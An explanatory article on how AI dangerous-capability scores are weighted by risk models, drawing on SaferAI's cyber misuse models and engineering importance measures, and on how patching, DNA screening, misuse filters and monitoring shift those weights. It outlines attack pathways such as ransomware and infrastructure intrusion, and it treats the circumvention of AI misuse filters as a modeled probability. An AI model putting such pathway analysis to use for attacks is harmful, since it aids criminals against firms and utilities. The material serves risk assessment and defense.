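# How patching, screening, filters and monitoring change the risk weights of AI capabilities

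## What a capability risk weight is and how it is derived

AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or planning the production of a pathogen. A test usually consists of many tasks and produces a list of the ones the system completed. To compare how dangerous two systems are, people condense each system's list into a single score. A capability risk weight is a number that sets how much an ability counts in that score.

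The weights come from models of how harm happens, and anyone who tries to cause harm faces defenses. A defense is anything that lowers the chance or size of the harm, whoever runs it. Software companies patch flaws in their products, DNA synthesis companies screen orders, and AI developers block some requests and monitor their services for abuse. As these defenses improve or weaken, attackers need some abilities more and others less. Weights that were accurate when calculated can therefore become inaccurate, so people who publish weighted scores have to decide whether to keep the original weights or continue updating them.

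### Why a single score needs weights

The simplest score is the percentage of tasks that a system completes, which treats every task as equally important. Suppose a test covers two abilities, writing deceptive emails and exploiting flaws in server software. One system completes 90% of the email tasks and 30% of the server tasks, and another does the reverse. Both average 60%. But if exploiting servers contributes four times as much to expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability), the second system is the more dangerous. A weighted sum registers the difference:

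S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the share of one capability's tasks that the system completes, and each w is that capability's weight. The weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.2 for emails and 0.8 for servers, the first system scores 0.42 and the second 0.78. A capability weight is the share a capability gets in such a score, based on its contribution to expected harm.

Test results alone cannot establish how much a capability contributes to risk. A test shows whether a system can exploit a server, but not how many criminals would use that ability, how often their attacks would succeed, or how much the damage would cost. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk model that takes capability scores as inputs and produces a likelihood and amount of harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson,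 Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same capability can be tolerable in one setting and intolerable in another, depending on current threats and available defenses.

A weighted sum lets strength in one step of an attack make up for weakness in another, but most attacks need every step to succeed. A system could therefore score high while lacking an ability the attack needs, and the attack would fail unless a human attacker did that part. For this reason, the sum can summarize risk but cannot replace the model it is based on.

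### How a risk model is built

A harm pathway is a sequence of steps that leads from someone's intent, or from a system's action, to large-scale harm. A risk model is a causal model that assigns a probability to each step of a pathway and a size to the resulting harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the product of three terms: how often someone starts down the pathway, the probability that the whole sequence then happens, and the harm that results.

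The most detailed published application concerns cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine risk models. Most of the work came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. The paper splits the first of the three terms in two, giving four risk factors: the number of actors, the number of attempts each actor makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The method has six steps.

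The team first chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations in the methodology paper. The team kept those that were realistic according to history and expert advice, seemed likely to be affected by AI, and did not duplicate one another. They classified attackers on a scale from the research organization RAND that runs from OC1, an amateur's operation, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

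| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Small and medium firms, regional banks | Deceptive emails, then a falsified invoice |
| Data breach | OC2 | Data-rich organizations such as clinics and law firms | Purchased passwords, data theft, extortion |
| Access broker | OC2 | Small and medium firms | Emails that install password-stealing software; sale of the passwords |
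| Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecom firms | Flooding a service with traffic |
| Small-firm ransomware | OC3 | Firms with 75–250 employees | Flaw in a public web application; theft and encryption of data |
| Large-firm ransomware | OC3 | Firms with $250 million to $1 billion in revenue | The same |
| Small infrastructure | OC4 | Regional electricity distributor | Move from office network to control systems; power cuts |
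| Large infrastructure | OC4 | Multi-state electric utility | The same, on a larger scale |
| Espionage | OC5 | Large aerospace and weapons contractor | Malware that rewrites itself; theft of designs |

In the second step, the team broke each attack into parts taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behavior into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or stealing data. They included a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The probability that the attack succeeds is then the product of the probabilities that each tactic succeeds, given success in the tactic before.

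Third, they estimated a baseline, the level of risk when attackers get no significant help from AI. For the small-firm ransomware model, they began with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware that others develop and who share the proceeds. They assumed that roughly 200 of these were professional groups of about ten people, that 40% of the groups attacked small firms, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the remaining groups broke in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups, each making 200 attempts a year. With a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage per success, the baseline is about $102 million a year. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. To test whether such reviews catch errors, the team once falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three.

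In the fourth step, they chose two sets of test tasks as indicators of AI capability. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. The tasks don't fully match the nine scenarios. Neither set tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, although two of the scenarios begin with deceptive emails.

The fifth step links the indicators to the risk factors. The team asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, and to estimate a risk factor for attackers with full access to that system. Nine human experts did this for small-firm ransomware, each making 50 estimates (ten factors at five levels of difficulty). For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts. In the sixth step, the team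 combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from each expert's range many thousands of times to get a distribution of total risk.

### From a risk model to a share of the uplift

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, volume or reach that comes from using AI. Murray and colleagues measure the gain in success by dividing the probability of a successful attack with AI by the probability without it. To measure the gain in volume, they multiply the number of actors by the number of attempts, then divide the result with AI by the result without it. Reach, the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims, has no simple formula, so they compare pairs of small and large targets in two kinds of attack.

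To find out which factor drives the total, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. The four risk factors multiply together, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so once the team worked with the logarithm of total risk the order stopped mattering. Each factor's contribution is just the logarithm of its value with AI over its value without. Writing U for the average value with AI and B for the average baseline value:

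share of factor i = 100% × ln(Uᵢ / Bᵢ) ÷ ( |ln(U₁ / B₁)| + … + |ln(Uₙ / Bₙ)| )

The denominator is the sum of the contributions' absolute values, which lets the team compare scenarios. As an illustration, if AI doubled the number of groups in the ransomware baseline from 10 to 20, quadrupled the chance of success from 6.4% to 25.6%, and changed nothing else, risk would rise eightfold to about $819 million. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69 and that of 4 is 1.39, so the number of actors gets a third of the uplift and the probability of success gets two thirds. If AI also halved the number of attempts, the shares would be 25% for actors, 50% for success and −25% for attempts.

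The formula divides up the change in risk that AI makes, not the total risk, so an essential step that attackers already manage without AI gets a share near zero. Some other shares are zero because the team, to save effort, did not ask for new estimates of any step with a baseline probability of 85% or more. They often set reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a victim, at 100%. AI may well improve reconnaissance, but the gain then appears under later steps such as execution.

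If nobody attempts a certain attack without AI, the baseline number of actors is zero and the ratio is undefined. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant, and concede that quantifying such a case is a different kind of task. A pathway is live if actors have a non-negligible probability of completing it against the defenses now in place. The formula works best for pathways that were already live before AI.

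### Which steps received the most

With the best AI systems of October 2025, total risk exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing rose the most. No single risk factor dominated across the scenarios, although the number of attempts per actor was never the largest. The team also applied the formula to the steps within an attack. The team's summary lists three steps that gained most from AI: execution (running the attacker's code on a victim's machine), impact (doing damage, such as encrypting files) and initial access. The detailed results add lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) and privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's rights).

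Initial access is among the most important steps in many scenarios but has a negative share in others. Some negative shares reflect the language model's estimate that the AI tools of the time would hinder a skilled attacker. Others look like an artifact of the simulated experts' ranges, which tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. Such ranges lower an average even when nobody believes the attack has become harder. The team calls its results "illustrative" and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but thinks its models can help with ranking and the direction of change. That caution seems right, because only one scenario rests on human estimates of uplift and the human and language model estimates differed widely for some quantities.

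Murray and colleagues do not convert these shares into capability weights. To do so, one would first have to group the risk factors by the capability that drives them. In the small-firm ransomware model, BountyBench tasks inform initial access, execution, privilege escalation and the numbers of actors and attempts, while Cybench tasks inform the rest, so one could add up the shares for each benchmark. (The team admit that neither set of tasks suits lateral movement or ransom negotiation.) One would then have to combine the nine scenarios, most naturally by weighting each in proportion to its expected harm, and decide what to do with negative shares, since a danger score should hardly fall because a system got better at something.

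The weights would also depend on how capable the AI already is. The team ran their models again for a hypothetical system that solves every task in both sets and got different shares. For instance, according to the simulated experts, the systems of 2025 could give no meaningful help with sophisticated exploits in the large-infrastructure scenario, but the hypothetical system probably could.

### What the models hold fixed

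Murray and colleagues describe their models as "static, forward-looking mappings" from AI capabilities to risk. The models are forward-looking because anyone can enter a future AI system's test results and get a risk estimate. They are static because they assume that the experts' estimated relationship between test results and risk stays the same, along with everything else about the world.

The baseline in these models already includes victims' ordinary defenses, as they were during the two or three years that most of the data cover. For example, the estimate that ransomware groups succeed at the impact step 80% of the time draws on a figure that 58% of backups fail when a company tries to restore from them. The team left out defenders' responses to AI-assisted attacks because it thinks attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, but says it could add them later.

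They also left out safeguards, the defenses an AI developer adds to its own model or service, such as a filter that blocks requests for malware. They assumed that attackers get unrestricted access to the AI system, either by circumventing the safeguards or by modifying a model whose files are public, because the safeguards on even the leading models of 2025 could still be circumvented. They suggested that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

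The undefended weight of a capability is the weight it would have if a named defense were absent, and its defended weight is the weight it has with that defense working as it now does. The SaferAI models would yield undefended weights with respect to developers' safeguards, but something close to defended weights, a few years out of date, with respect to the backups, firewalls and other protections that small firms already had. Treating the numbers as a description of present danger would therefore mix undefended and defended weights.

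The team write that cybercrime keeps changing as attackers, defenders and police react to one another, and that risk models will need constant updating and eventual replacement. Touzet and colleagues likewise call for modeling that is "dynamic and iterative" and incorporates new evaluations and incidents. Neither paper gives a schedule for updates.

Updating is more central to the proposal by Jackson and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. They recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. New evidence about one node changes the probabilities for the others, following the rules of probability. Their sketch of a network for phishing has nodes for the attacker's side, such as how well the AI writes, and for the defender's side, such as the quality of email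 filtering. It ends in the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. If a filter lets through 20% of such emails and employees open 30% of those they receive, that probability is 6%. If new tests show that the filter lets through 40%, the probability can be updated to 12% without rebuilding the model.

The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, but they differ from those Jackson and colleagues propose in content and intended use. Jackson and colleagues give defenses their own nodes and treat regular updating as a core assumption. They prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, an older engineering method that traces a failure back to its causes, because the fixed structure of a fault tree is poorly suited to changing probabilities. Their approach is still a plan, and they have built only toy networks. They report that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities.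 They also call long-term maintenance "non-trivial", since a network's structure needs review as well as its probabilities.

### Where defenses act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort defenses by the part of a risk model they affect. It describes five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Capability modification acts on the first two steps. A developer may decide not to build a certain ability, train a system to refuse dangerous requests, or offer the system only through a service that the developer can monitor. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the last three steps. The paper compares the two approaches to cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world in climate policy.

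Adaptation in turn takes three forms, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write emails tailored to a company's employees. The company can help to avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend against the emails that still arrive, by training staff to recognize them and by limiting who can open sensitive files. And it can remedy a theft that happens anyway, for instance by having kept false documents among the real ones so that the buyer cannot trust the haul. ("Defend" is narrower here than "defense" in general, which covers all of these measures.)

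In this scheme, misuse filters and the monitoring of AI services are capability modification. Software patching belongs under defend, because it makes an attempted attack fail. DNA synthesis screening fits best under avoid, because it denies a would-be attacker a material they need. The forms of adaptation roughly match the four risk factors. Avoidance mostly lowers the number of actors and attempts, defending lowers the probability of success, and remedies lower the damage. The SaferAI formula calculates its shares from the gap between a factor's value with AI and its value without AI, and capability modification narrows that gap.

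Attackers respond to stronger defenses by substitution, which means moving from a pathway that has become harder to another that has not. The security company Arctic Wolf, in a 2025 report that Murray and colleagues cite, observes that criminals turned to stealing data to keep their leverage as organizations got better at recovering encrypted files. The ransomware group Cl0p, once known for both encrypting and stealing data, now increasingly just steals it. If enough groups do the same, skill at encrypting a victim's files will contribute less to expected harm, and its true weight will fall.

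Weight drift is a change over time in the true weights. It differs from a correction, which fixes an estimate that was already wrong when researchers made it. For example, if ransomware groups turned out to have always failed at encryption more often than the SaferAI team thought, changing the weight would be a correction. Better data in 2025 would have prevented that error, but not drift that began in 2026.

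## How a defense changes a capability's weight

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who held a workshop on the subject with 22 experts, report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models are snapshots of one likely attack against an assumed set of defenses. Attackers and defenders both change their methods from month to month, so a snapshot's weights become inaccurate. The size of the error depends on which pathways a new defense affects and on how the model converts probabilities into shares.

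### Which pathways are live

A pathway is live if actors have a non-negligible probability of completing it against present defenses. To decide whether a pathway is live, a modeler has to choose a time period, a number of attempts, and a threshold below which a probability counts as negligible.

The number of attempts matters because small chances add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a defense stops all but one attempt in 10,000, five attempts a year have a 0.05% chance of producing a success. The ten ransomware groups in SaferAI's small-firm model make 2,000 attempts a year between them, which would give an 18% chance. A defense that largely closes a pathway to attackers who rarely try can therefore leave it open to an industry. The right n is the number of attempts that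 actors could make if they chose this pathway, which may be more than they made last year, since attackers switch routes.

Whether a probability is negligible depends on the size of the harm. A 0.05% yearly chance of one ransomware payment hardly matters to a country, but the same chance of a pandemic that kills a million people amounts to 500 expected deaths a year. Some industries have an official threshold. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Jackson and colleagues find that most AI thresholds are still qualitative and use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", so for now modelers have to pick their own figure and state it.

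A pathway can be live, meaning that actors could use it, and still have almost no weight, because weights depend on the harm expected from what actors are likely to do. If few criminals currently attempt a certain kind of attack, the capabilities it needs will get little weight from it, even if the attack would usually work.

### A pathway that only one filter blocks

The definition is harder to apply when only one safeguard prevents an attack. Suppose a pathway needs an ability that only one company's AI system can supply, and the only thing that would stop the attack is the company's misuse filter, which blocks requests for that ability.

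Like other defenses, a filter leaves a pathway as a significant risk only if it fails often enough. Suppose actors would make 100 attempts a year, the filter lets them get the help they want in 1% of those attempts, and 5% of the attempts with help succeed. The expected number of successes is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years, compared with five a year without the filter. Most people would call that rate negligible for a stolen database, but the pathway is still a significant risk if the harm is a catastrophe. The 1% is the access probability, which Murray and colleagues left out of their cyber models but expect to matter more as safeguards improve.

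A capability's weight also depends on other companies' decisions. If a second company offers an equally capable system whose filter lets half of all attempts through, an actor who tries both systems gets help with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.5, or about 50%, assuming the filters fail independently. Expected successes rise to about 2.5 a year. If someone publishes the files of an equally capable model, the access probability rises to 1. In both cases the pathway becomes live even though the first company's filter works as well as before.

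As long as the filter works and the ability has no other source, the pathway is not live and adds almost nothing to the capability's defended weight (the weight with the defense working as it now does). The undefended weight, which assumes there is no filter, could be large. A company that cited the low defended weight as a reason to remove the filter would be arguing in a circle, because the weight is low only while the filter is there. The undefended weight is therefore the right one for deciding whether to keep a defense, though comparing the present danger of two AI systems calls for the defended weight.

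### How a step's probability becomes a weight

Since the late 1960s, engineers have developed ways to measure how much each part of a machine contributes to the risk that the whole machine fails. Karanta's *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology* surveys these "importance measures". They also apply to harm pathways if we replace a part's failure with an attacker's success at a step.

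Birnbaum importance is the partial derivative ∂R/∂p, the rate at which the probability of harm R changes with the probability p that attackers succeed at one step. In most risk models, R is linear in each step's probability, so Birnbaum importance equals the risk if attackers always succeed at the step minus the risk if they never do.

Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, reports the main criticism of this measure, which is that it ignores the step's own probability. A step that attackers manage 1% of the time can have the same Birnbaum importance as one they manage 90% of the time. The proportional form of the measure corrects for this. Engineers call it criticality importance and economists call it elasticity:

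E = (∂R/∂p) × (p/R)

An elasticity of 0.7 means that raising the step's probability by 1% of its current value raises the risk by 0.7%. Because percentages have no units, one can compare a probability's elasticity with that of the number of attempts per year. Borgonovo warns that Birnbaum importance does not allow such comparisons.

The example below uses weights that add up to 1, calculated by dividing each elasticity by the sum of all the elasticities. The weight of a group of steps is the sum of the steps' weights, whereas neither Birnbaum importance nor elasticity has a version for groups. This suits AI because one capability often helps with several steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with skills useful for writing malware probably also has skills useful for keeping it from being detected. Because the weights describe small changes, they need to be recalculated after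 a large change in a defense.

### A patch on one of two routes

In this invented example, attackers can get into a company's network by finding an exploitable software flaw, at which they succeed with probability 0.4, or by phishing, at which they succeed with probability 0.2. Either way, they must then move around inside the network, which they manage with probability 0.5. They make 100 attempts a year by each route, and the company's other defenses fail half the time on both. Every successful attack does the same damage. The expected numbers of successes are:

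exploit route: 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10

phishing route: 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5

If attackers got 1% better at finding exploits, the ten successes on that route would grow by 1%, so the elasticity of exploit-finding is 10/15. The elasticity of phishing is 5/15. Every attack needs movement inside the network, so the elasticity of network movement is 1. Dividing each elasticity by their sum, 2, gives weights of 0.333 for exploit-finding, 0.167 for phishing and 0.5 for network movement.

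The company then starts installing software patches much faster, and the defenses on the exploit route fail only 10% of the time. That route now yields two successes a year instead of ten, while phishing still yields five.

| Step | Birnbaum importance before | Birnbaum importance after | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-finding | 25 | 5 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| Network movement | 30 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
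| Phishing | 25 | 25 | 0.167 | 0.357 |

(Birnbaum importance here is the number of extra successes a year if attackers went from never managing the step to always managing it.)

The weight of phishing more than doubles, although attackers are no better at phishing and do no more damage with it. Its Birnbaum importance stays at 25. The weight rises because it is a share of the total, which has fallen from 15 successes to seven.

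Such a shift can reverse a comparison between AI systems. Suppose one system completes 90% of the exploit-finding tasks in a test, 50% of the network-movement tasks and 20% of the phishing tasks, while another completes 20%, 50% and 90%. The first system scores 0.58 and the second 0.47 with the old weights, but they score 0.45 and 0.60 with the new ones, so anyone still using the old weights would misjudge which system is more dangerous.

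Nuclear engineers see the same effect when they make plants safer. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, by Laitonen and Niemelä of Finland's nuclear safety regulator, gives the example of a water line with one pump and one valve. The pump is by far the weakest part, so the engineers add a second pump and valve in parallel. This lowers the probability that the system fails from about 1% to about 0.002%, but the unchanged pipe's share of the risk rises from 0.1% to 47%. (In this kind of model, the share equals the elasticity.) The pipe's Birnbaum importance stays the same.

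Laitonen and Niemelä conclude that analysts who study changes to a system should look at each part's Birnbaum importance and failure probability, which move only if the change affects the part. People who publish capability weights could follow this advice by giving absolute figures next to the shares. Readers would then see that phishing gained weight while the harm from it stayed the same.

The weight of network movement stays steady partly because both routes in the example happen to have two steps. If the phishing route had a third step, such as writing malware, and still produced five successes a year, the elasticities would add up to more than 2, and the patch would lower the weight of network movement from 0.43 to 0.37.

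### What undefended and defended weights measure

To find a capability's undefended weight, a modeler sets one named defense to "absent", leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and recalculates all the weights. The defended weight comes from the same calculation with the defense at its present strength. In the example, where the defense is faster patching, exploit-finding has an undefended weight of 0.333 and a defended weight of 0.143.

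Readers cannot interpret an "undefended weight" unless they know which defense is missing. Without faster patching, the exploit route still has its older defenses, which fail half the time. If these were removed too, the route would yield 20 successes a year and exploit-finding would have a weight of 0.4.

Karanta defines a related engineering measure, risk achievement worth, as the risk if a component fails divided by the present risk. For faster patching it is 15/7, so losing the patches would roughly double the number of successful attacks. This ratio measures how much harm a defense prevents, while the undefended weights show which abilities would cause that harm. A defense that protects all routes equally can have a high risk achievement worth without changing the weights.

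An undefended weight is easiest to calculate in a model that represents defenses explicitly, such as the Berkeley team's Bayesian networks, where the modeler only has to change one node. But Jackson and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops. It therefore cannot directly represent attackers adapting to a defense and defenders then changing the defense in response. An undefended weight from such a network is an estimate for a world in which the defense disappears and nobody reacts.

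### Drift, correction, noise and AI progress

Weight drift concerns the true weights, the ones that a model with the right structure and the right probabilities would give. Nobody can observe these directly. People see only estimates, and an estimate can change for several reasons. If w is a true weight, ŵ is the estimate and e is the error, then between two dates:

ŵ₂ − ŵ₁ = (w₂ − w₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

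The first bracket is drift. The second contains corrections and noise, which varies by chance.

Suppose that analysts looking back at the two-route example find that the defenses on the phishing route had always failed 80% of the time, not 50%. Phishing was then causing eight successes a year, and its weight before the patch should have been 0.222 instead of 0.167. This is a correction, because scores that used the old figure were wrong when they came out, whereas after drift the old scores are still right for their date. The workshop participants wanted modelers to record the assumption behind every parameter, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. Analysts can then check whether the original evidence was bad or the world has changed.

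Random noise in the estimated weights can easily be as large as the real change. Suppose someone estimates the weights each year by counting successful attacks on each route. The counts vary by chance, so the estimated weight of phishing would have a standard error of about 0.06 in the year before the patch and 0.09 in the year after. The true rise of 0.19 is less than two standard errors of the difference. A year of attack data would therefore not reliably show that a patch had more than doubled a weight. Someone could detect the change much sooner by measuring how fast companies install patches.

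Expert estimates are also noisy. In the small-firm ransomware model, the language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If Murray and colleagues had used human experts one year and the language model the next, the weights could have changed even if the actual risks had not.

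AI progress is easier to separate from drift in principle. When a new system completes more tasks, its results (the s terms in the weighted sum) go up, and the weights can stay the same. But once attackers start using better systems, the probabilities in the risk model change, so the true weights drift for a reason other than defenses.

Suppose that in the year of the patch, AI also doubles attackers' phishing success rate from 0.2 to 0.4. The exploit route now yields two successes and the phishing route ten, so the weight of phishing rises from 0.167 to 0.417. It would have risen to 0.25 with the AI improvement alone and to 0.357 with the patch alone. The patch thus adds 0.167 if we count the AI improvement first and 0.190 if we count the patch first. The Shapley method averages over the two orders, which attributes 0.18 of the rise to the patch and 0.07 to AI.

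This calculation needs separate measurements of AI and of defenses. Someone who recorded only the final risk estimate could not tell whether a weight had changed because AI got better at phishing or because companies got better at patching. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers keep both kinds of measurement. Its "key risk indicators" cover the capabilities of models and changes in the outside world, such as more criminals using AI. Its "key control indicators" set measurable targets for mitigations. Touzet and colleagues list modeling with both sets of indicators as a priority for future research.

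### When a defense leaves the weights alone

A defense that reduces successes on every pathway by the same proportion does not change the relative weights. If the company in the example halved the failure rate of its defenses on both routes, from 0.5 to 0.25, expected successes would fall to 5 and 2.5 and the weights would stay at 0.333, 0.5 and 0.167. The same would happen if it made movement inside the network twice as hard, because both routes depend on that step. Weights can therefore stay the same while defenses improve. A weighted score can rank AI systems by danger, but it would not change if the danger halved in this way.

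The logarithmic formula that Murray and colleagues use to divide up AI's uplift is also insensitive to a defense that multiplies a factor's values with and without AI by the same number, because it uses only the ratio of those values. In the earlier ransomware illustration, the rise in the chance of success from 6.4% without AI to 25.6% with it accounted for two thirds of the uplift. A defense that cut both percentages to a fifth of their original values, 1.28% and 5.12%, would leave the ratio at four and the share at two thirds.

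This result holds only within one scenario. The defense has also cut the expected harm from this kind of ransomware to a fifth of what it was. Anyone who weights scenarios by expected harm would now count this one less, which would change the final capability weights.

It also requires the defense to work equally well against attackers with and without AI, which is often unlikely. If the defense cut the success rate of unaided attackers to a fifth but that of AI users only to a half, the rates would be 1.28% and 12.8%. AI would then multiply the chance of success by ten, and the share of that factor would rise from 67% to 77%. A misuse filter tends to lower that share, because it hinders only the people who use the AI.

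Whether a defense changes the weights depends partly on how one defines them. Using elasticities means assuming that every step's probability could improve by the same percentage. If every probability could instead improve by the same number of percentage points, the weights are proportional to Birnbaum importance, as Borgonovo shows. In the two-route example, the patch would then lower the weight of exploit-finding from 0.31 to 0.11 and raise that of phishing from 0.31 to 0.57. The weight of network movement, which did not change under the elasticity definition, would fall from 0.38 to 0.32. The logarithmic shares within the exploit scenario would not change, provided the patch worked equally well against attackers with and without AI.

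All of these definitions are valid. Elasticities are useful for finding which ability matters most to present harm, and logarithmic shares for finding where AI has made the most difference. But a claim that weights are stable or unstable means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

### How a defense can raise a weight

In the two-route example, phishing's weight rose only because the other route shrank. A defense can also make an ability more valuable in absolute terms by making a task harder.

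Suppose that an attacker's chance of success depends on the attacker's skill minus the difficulty of the target, according to a logistic function:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

The function is an S-shaped curve. The chance P is 0.5 when skill equals difficulty, close to 0 when skill is far below it, and close to 1 when skill is far above it. The marginal value of skill is the slope of the curve, P(1 − P). It is highest when skill equals difficulty, because a little more skill often decides the outcome there.

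| Attacker's skill | Success at difficulty 0 | Marginal value of skill | Success at difficulty 2 | Marginal value of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 12% | 0.105 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 50% | 0.25 |

When defenders raise the difficulty from 0 to 2, both attackers do worse. But a little extra skill now helps the weaker attacker less than half as much as before, and it helps the stronger one more than twice as much, because the stronger one used to succeed nearly every time and had little to gain from improving.

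Defenses change the weights of test tasks just as much. Suppose an easy task shows a rise in skill from −1 to 1 and a hard task shows a rise from 1 to 3. At difficulty 0, the first rise adds 46 percentage points to the chance of success and the second adds 22, so the easy task should have a weight of 0.68 and the hard task 0.32. If defenses raise the difficulty to 2, the gains become 22 and 46 points and the weights swap. A test with too few hard tasks would then miss most of the differences in skill that matter.

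Some of the estimates in the SaferAI study fit this picture. The simulated experts often mentioned narrow bottlenecks that hold attackers back and said that AI would help attackers much more once it could overcome these bottlenecks, as one would expect when attackers are on the lower part of the curve. However, these are a language model's explanations of its own guesses, not observations of real attacks.

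The effect has two limits. First, if defenders raised the difficulty to 6, a little extra skill would be worth only 0.018 to the stronger attacker and 0.002 to the weaker one. The hard task would still get nearly all the weight, but the total would be very small. Second, the result concerns gains in percentage points. In proportional terms, the harder target makes skill more valuable to both attackers. Going from skill 0 to skill 1 multiplies the chance of success by about 1.5 at difficulty 0 and by about 2.3 at difficulty 2.

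### When a pathway opens or closes

Each defense so far has changed a probability in the risk model but left the pathways the same. A defense can also change the model's structure by closing a pathway, and attackers or new technology can change it by opening one.

If patching closed the exploit route completely, the weight of exploit-finding would fall to zero, and phishing and network movement would get 0.5 each. If attackers then found a way in through the company's suppliers that produced three successes a year, the model would need a new step with a weight of 0.19, and phishing would fall to 0.31. An analyst can update a value by replacing one number and recalculating, but for a new pathway, someone has to notice it, add it to the model, and find or write tasks that test the ability it requires. Until then, that ability has a weight of zero in the test, however dangerous it is. Jackson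 and colleagues observe that structural choices are hard to revisit once made.

The effect of eliminating one technique depends on how many techniques attackers need at a step and how many they can try. Murray and colleagues distinguish steps where attackers need every technique, steps where they can try several and need only one to work, and steps where they can try only one. Suppose two techniques have success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. If attackers need both, the chance of passing the step is 0.08, and eliminating either technique blocks the pathway. If they can try both and need only one to work, the chance is 0.52, and eliminating the better technique reduces it to 0.2.

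If they can try only one technique and always pick the better one, the weaker technique has no weight until a defense pushes the other below 0.2, and then it gets all the weight. Near such a threshold, a small change in a value has the same effect on the weights as a change of structure.

Taking the weights from structure alone would avoid most drift. *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024) describes three classes of importance measure, which go back to Birnbaum. The first uses only a component's position in the system. The second adds the components' reliability at a fixed time. The third uses the distribution of their lifetimes, so the ranking of components can vary over time. Structural importance, the first class, counts how often a step decides the outcome, assuming all combinations of success and failure at the other steps are equally likely.

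In the two-route example, network movement decides the outcome in three combinations out of four, and exploit-finding and phishing in one out of four each. The normalized structural weights are therefore 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The patch does not change them, because both routes remain open. They are stable because they leave out most of what makes one ability more dangerous than another, and they would be the same if phishing produced 500 successes a year instead of five. Karanta regards measures that assume equal probabilities as uninformative for this kind of reason.

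If nobody can currently perform a certain step, its probability and elasticity are both zero, even if everything else on the pathway is easy. Suppose that attackers would make 100 attempts a year on such a pathway and that a quarter would succeed if they could perform the missing step. The step has a weight of zero and a Birnbaum importance of 25. An AI system that supplied the missing ability would open the whole pathway, and analysts could not have seen this risk from the weights. Murray and colleagues argue that developers can concentrate their mitigations on a capability that unlocks a pathway. To find such capabilities, analysts have to keep closed pathways in the model and check the Birnbaum importance of the steps that block them.

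## Software patching

In the two-route example, faster patching more than halved the weight of exploit-finding. Exploit-finding combined three abilities: discovering flaws nobody else knows about, turning published fixes into attacks, and working fast enough to attack before people install a fix. Patching affects these abilities differently because they matter at different times in the life of a flaw.

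### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability, or security flaw, usually passes through six stages. The software's maintainers take over at the fourth.

| Stage | What happens | What an attacker needs at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds a possible flaw | Skill at finding unknown flaws |
| Verification | Researchers reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is | The same |
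| Disclosure | They report it privately to the maintainers | The same, unless the details leak |
| Fix | Maintainers write and test a correction | The same, unless the project does this work in public |
| Release | Maintainers publish the correction as a patch | Skill at turning a published fix into an attack |
| Installation | Users install the patch, some within hours and others after months | Speed at first, and later little more than a supply of unpatched machines |

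Before a patch is released, few people know about the flaw it fixes, so an attacker has to find the flaw independently. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Once released, the patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also shows attackers which part of the code was wrong. In *There's only so much code*, an analysis from Cisco's security research unit Talos, Dontje (2026) warns that AI lets attackers read patches faster.

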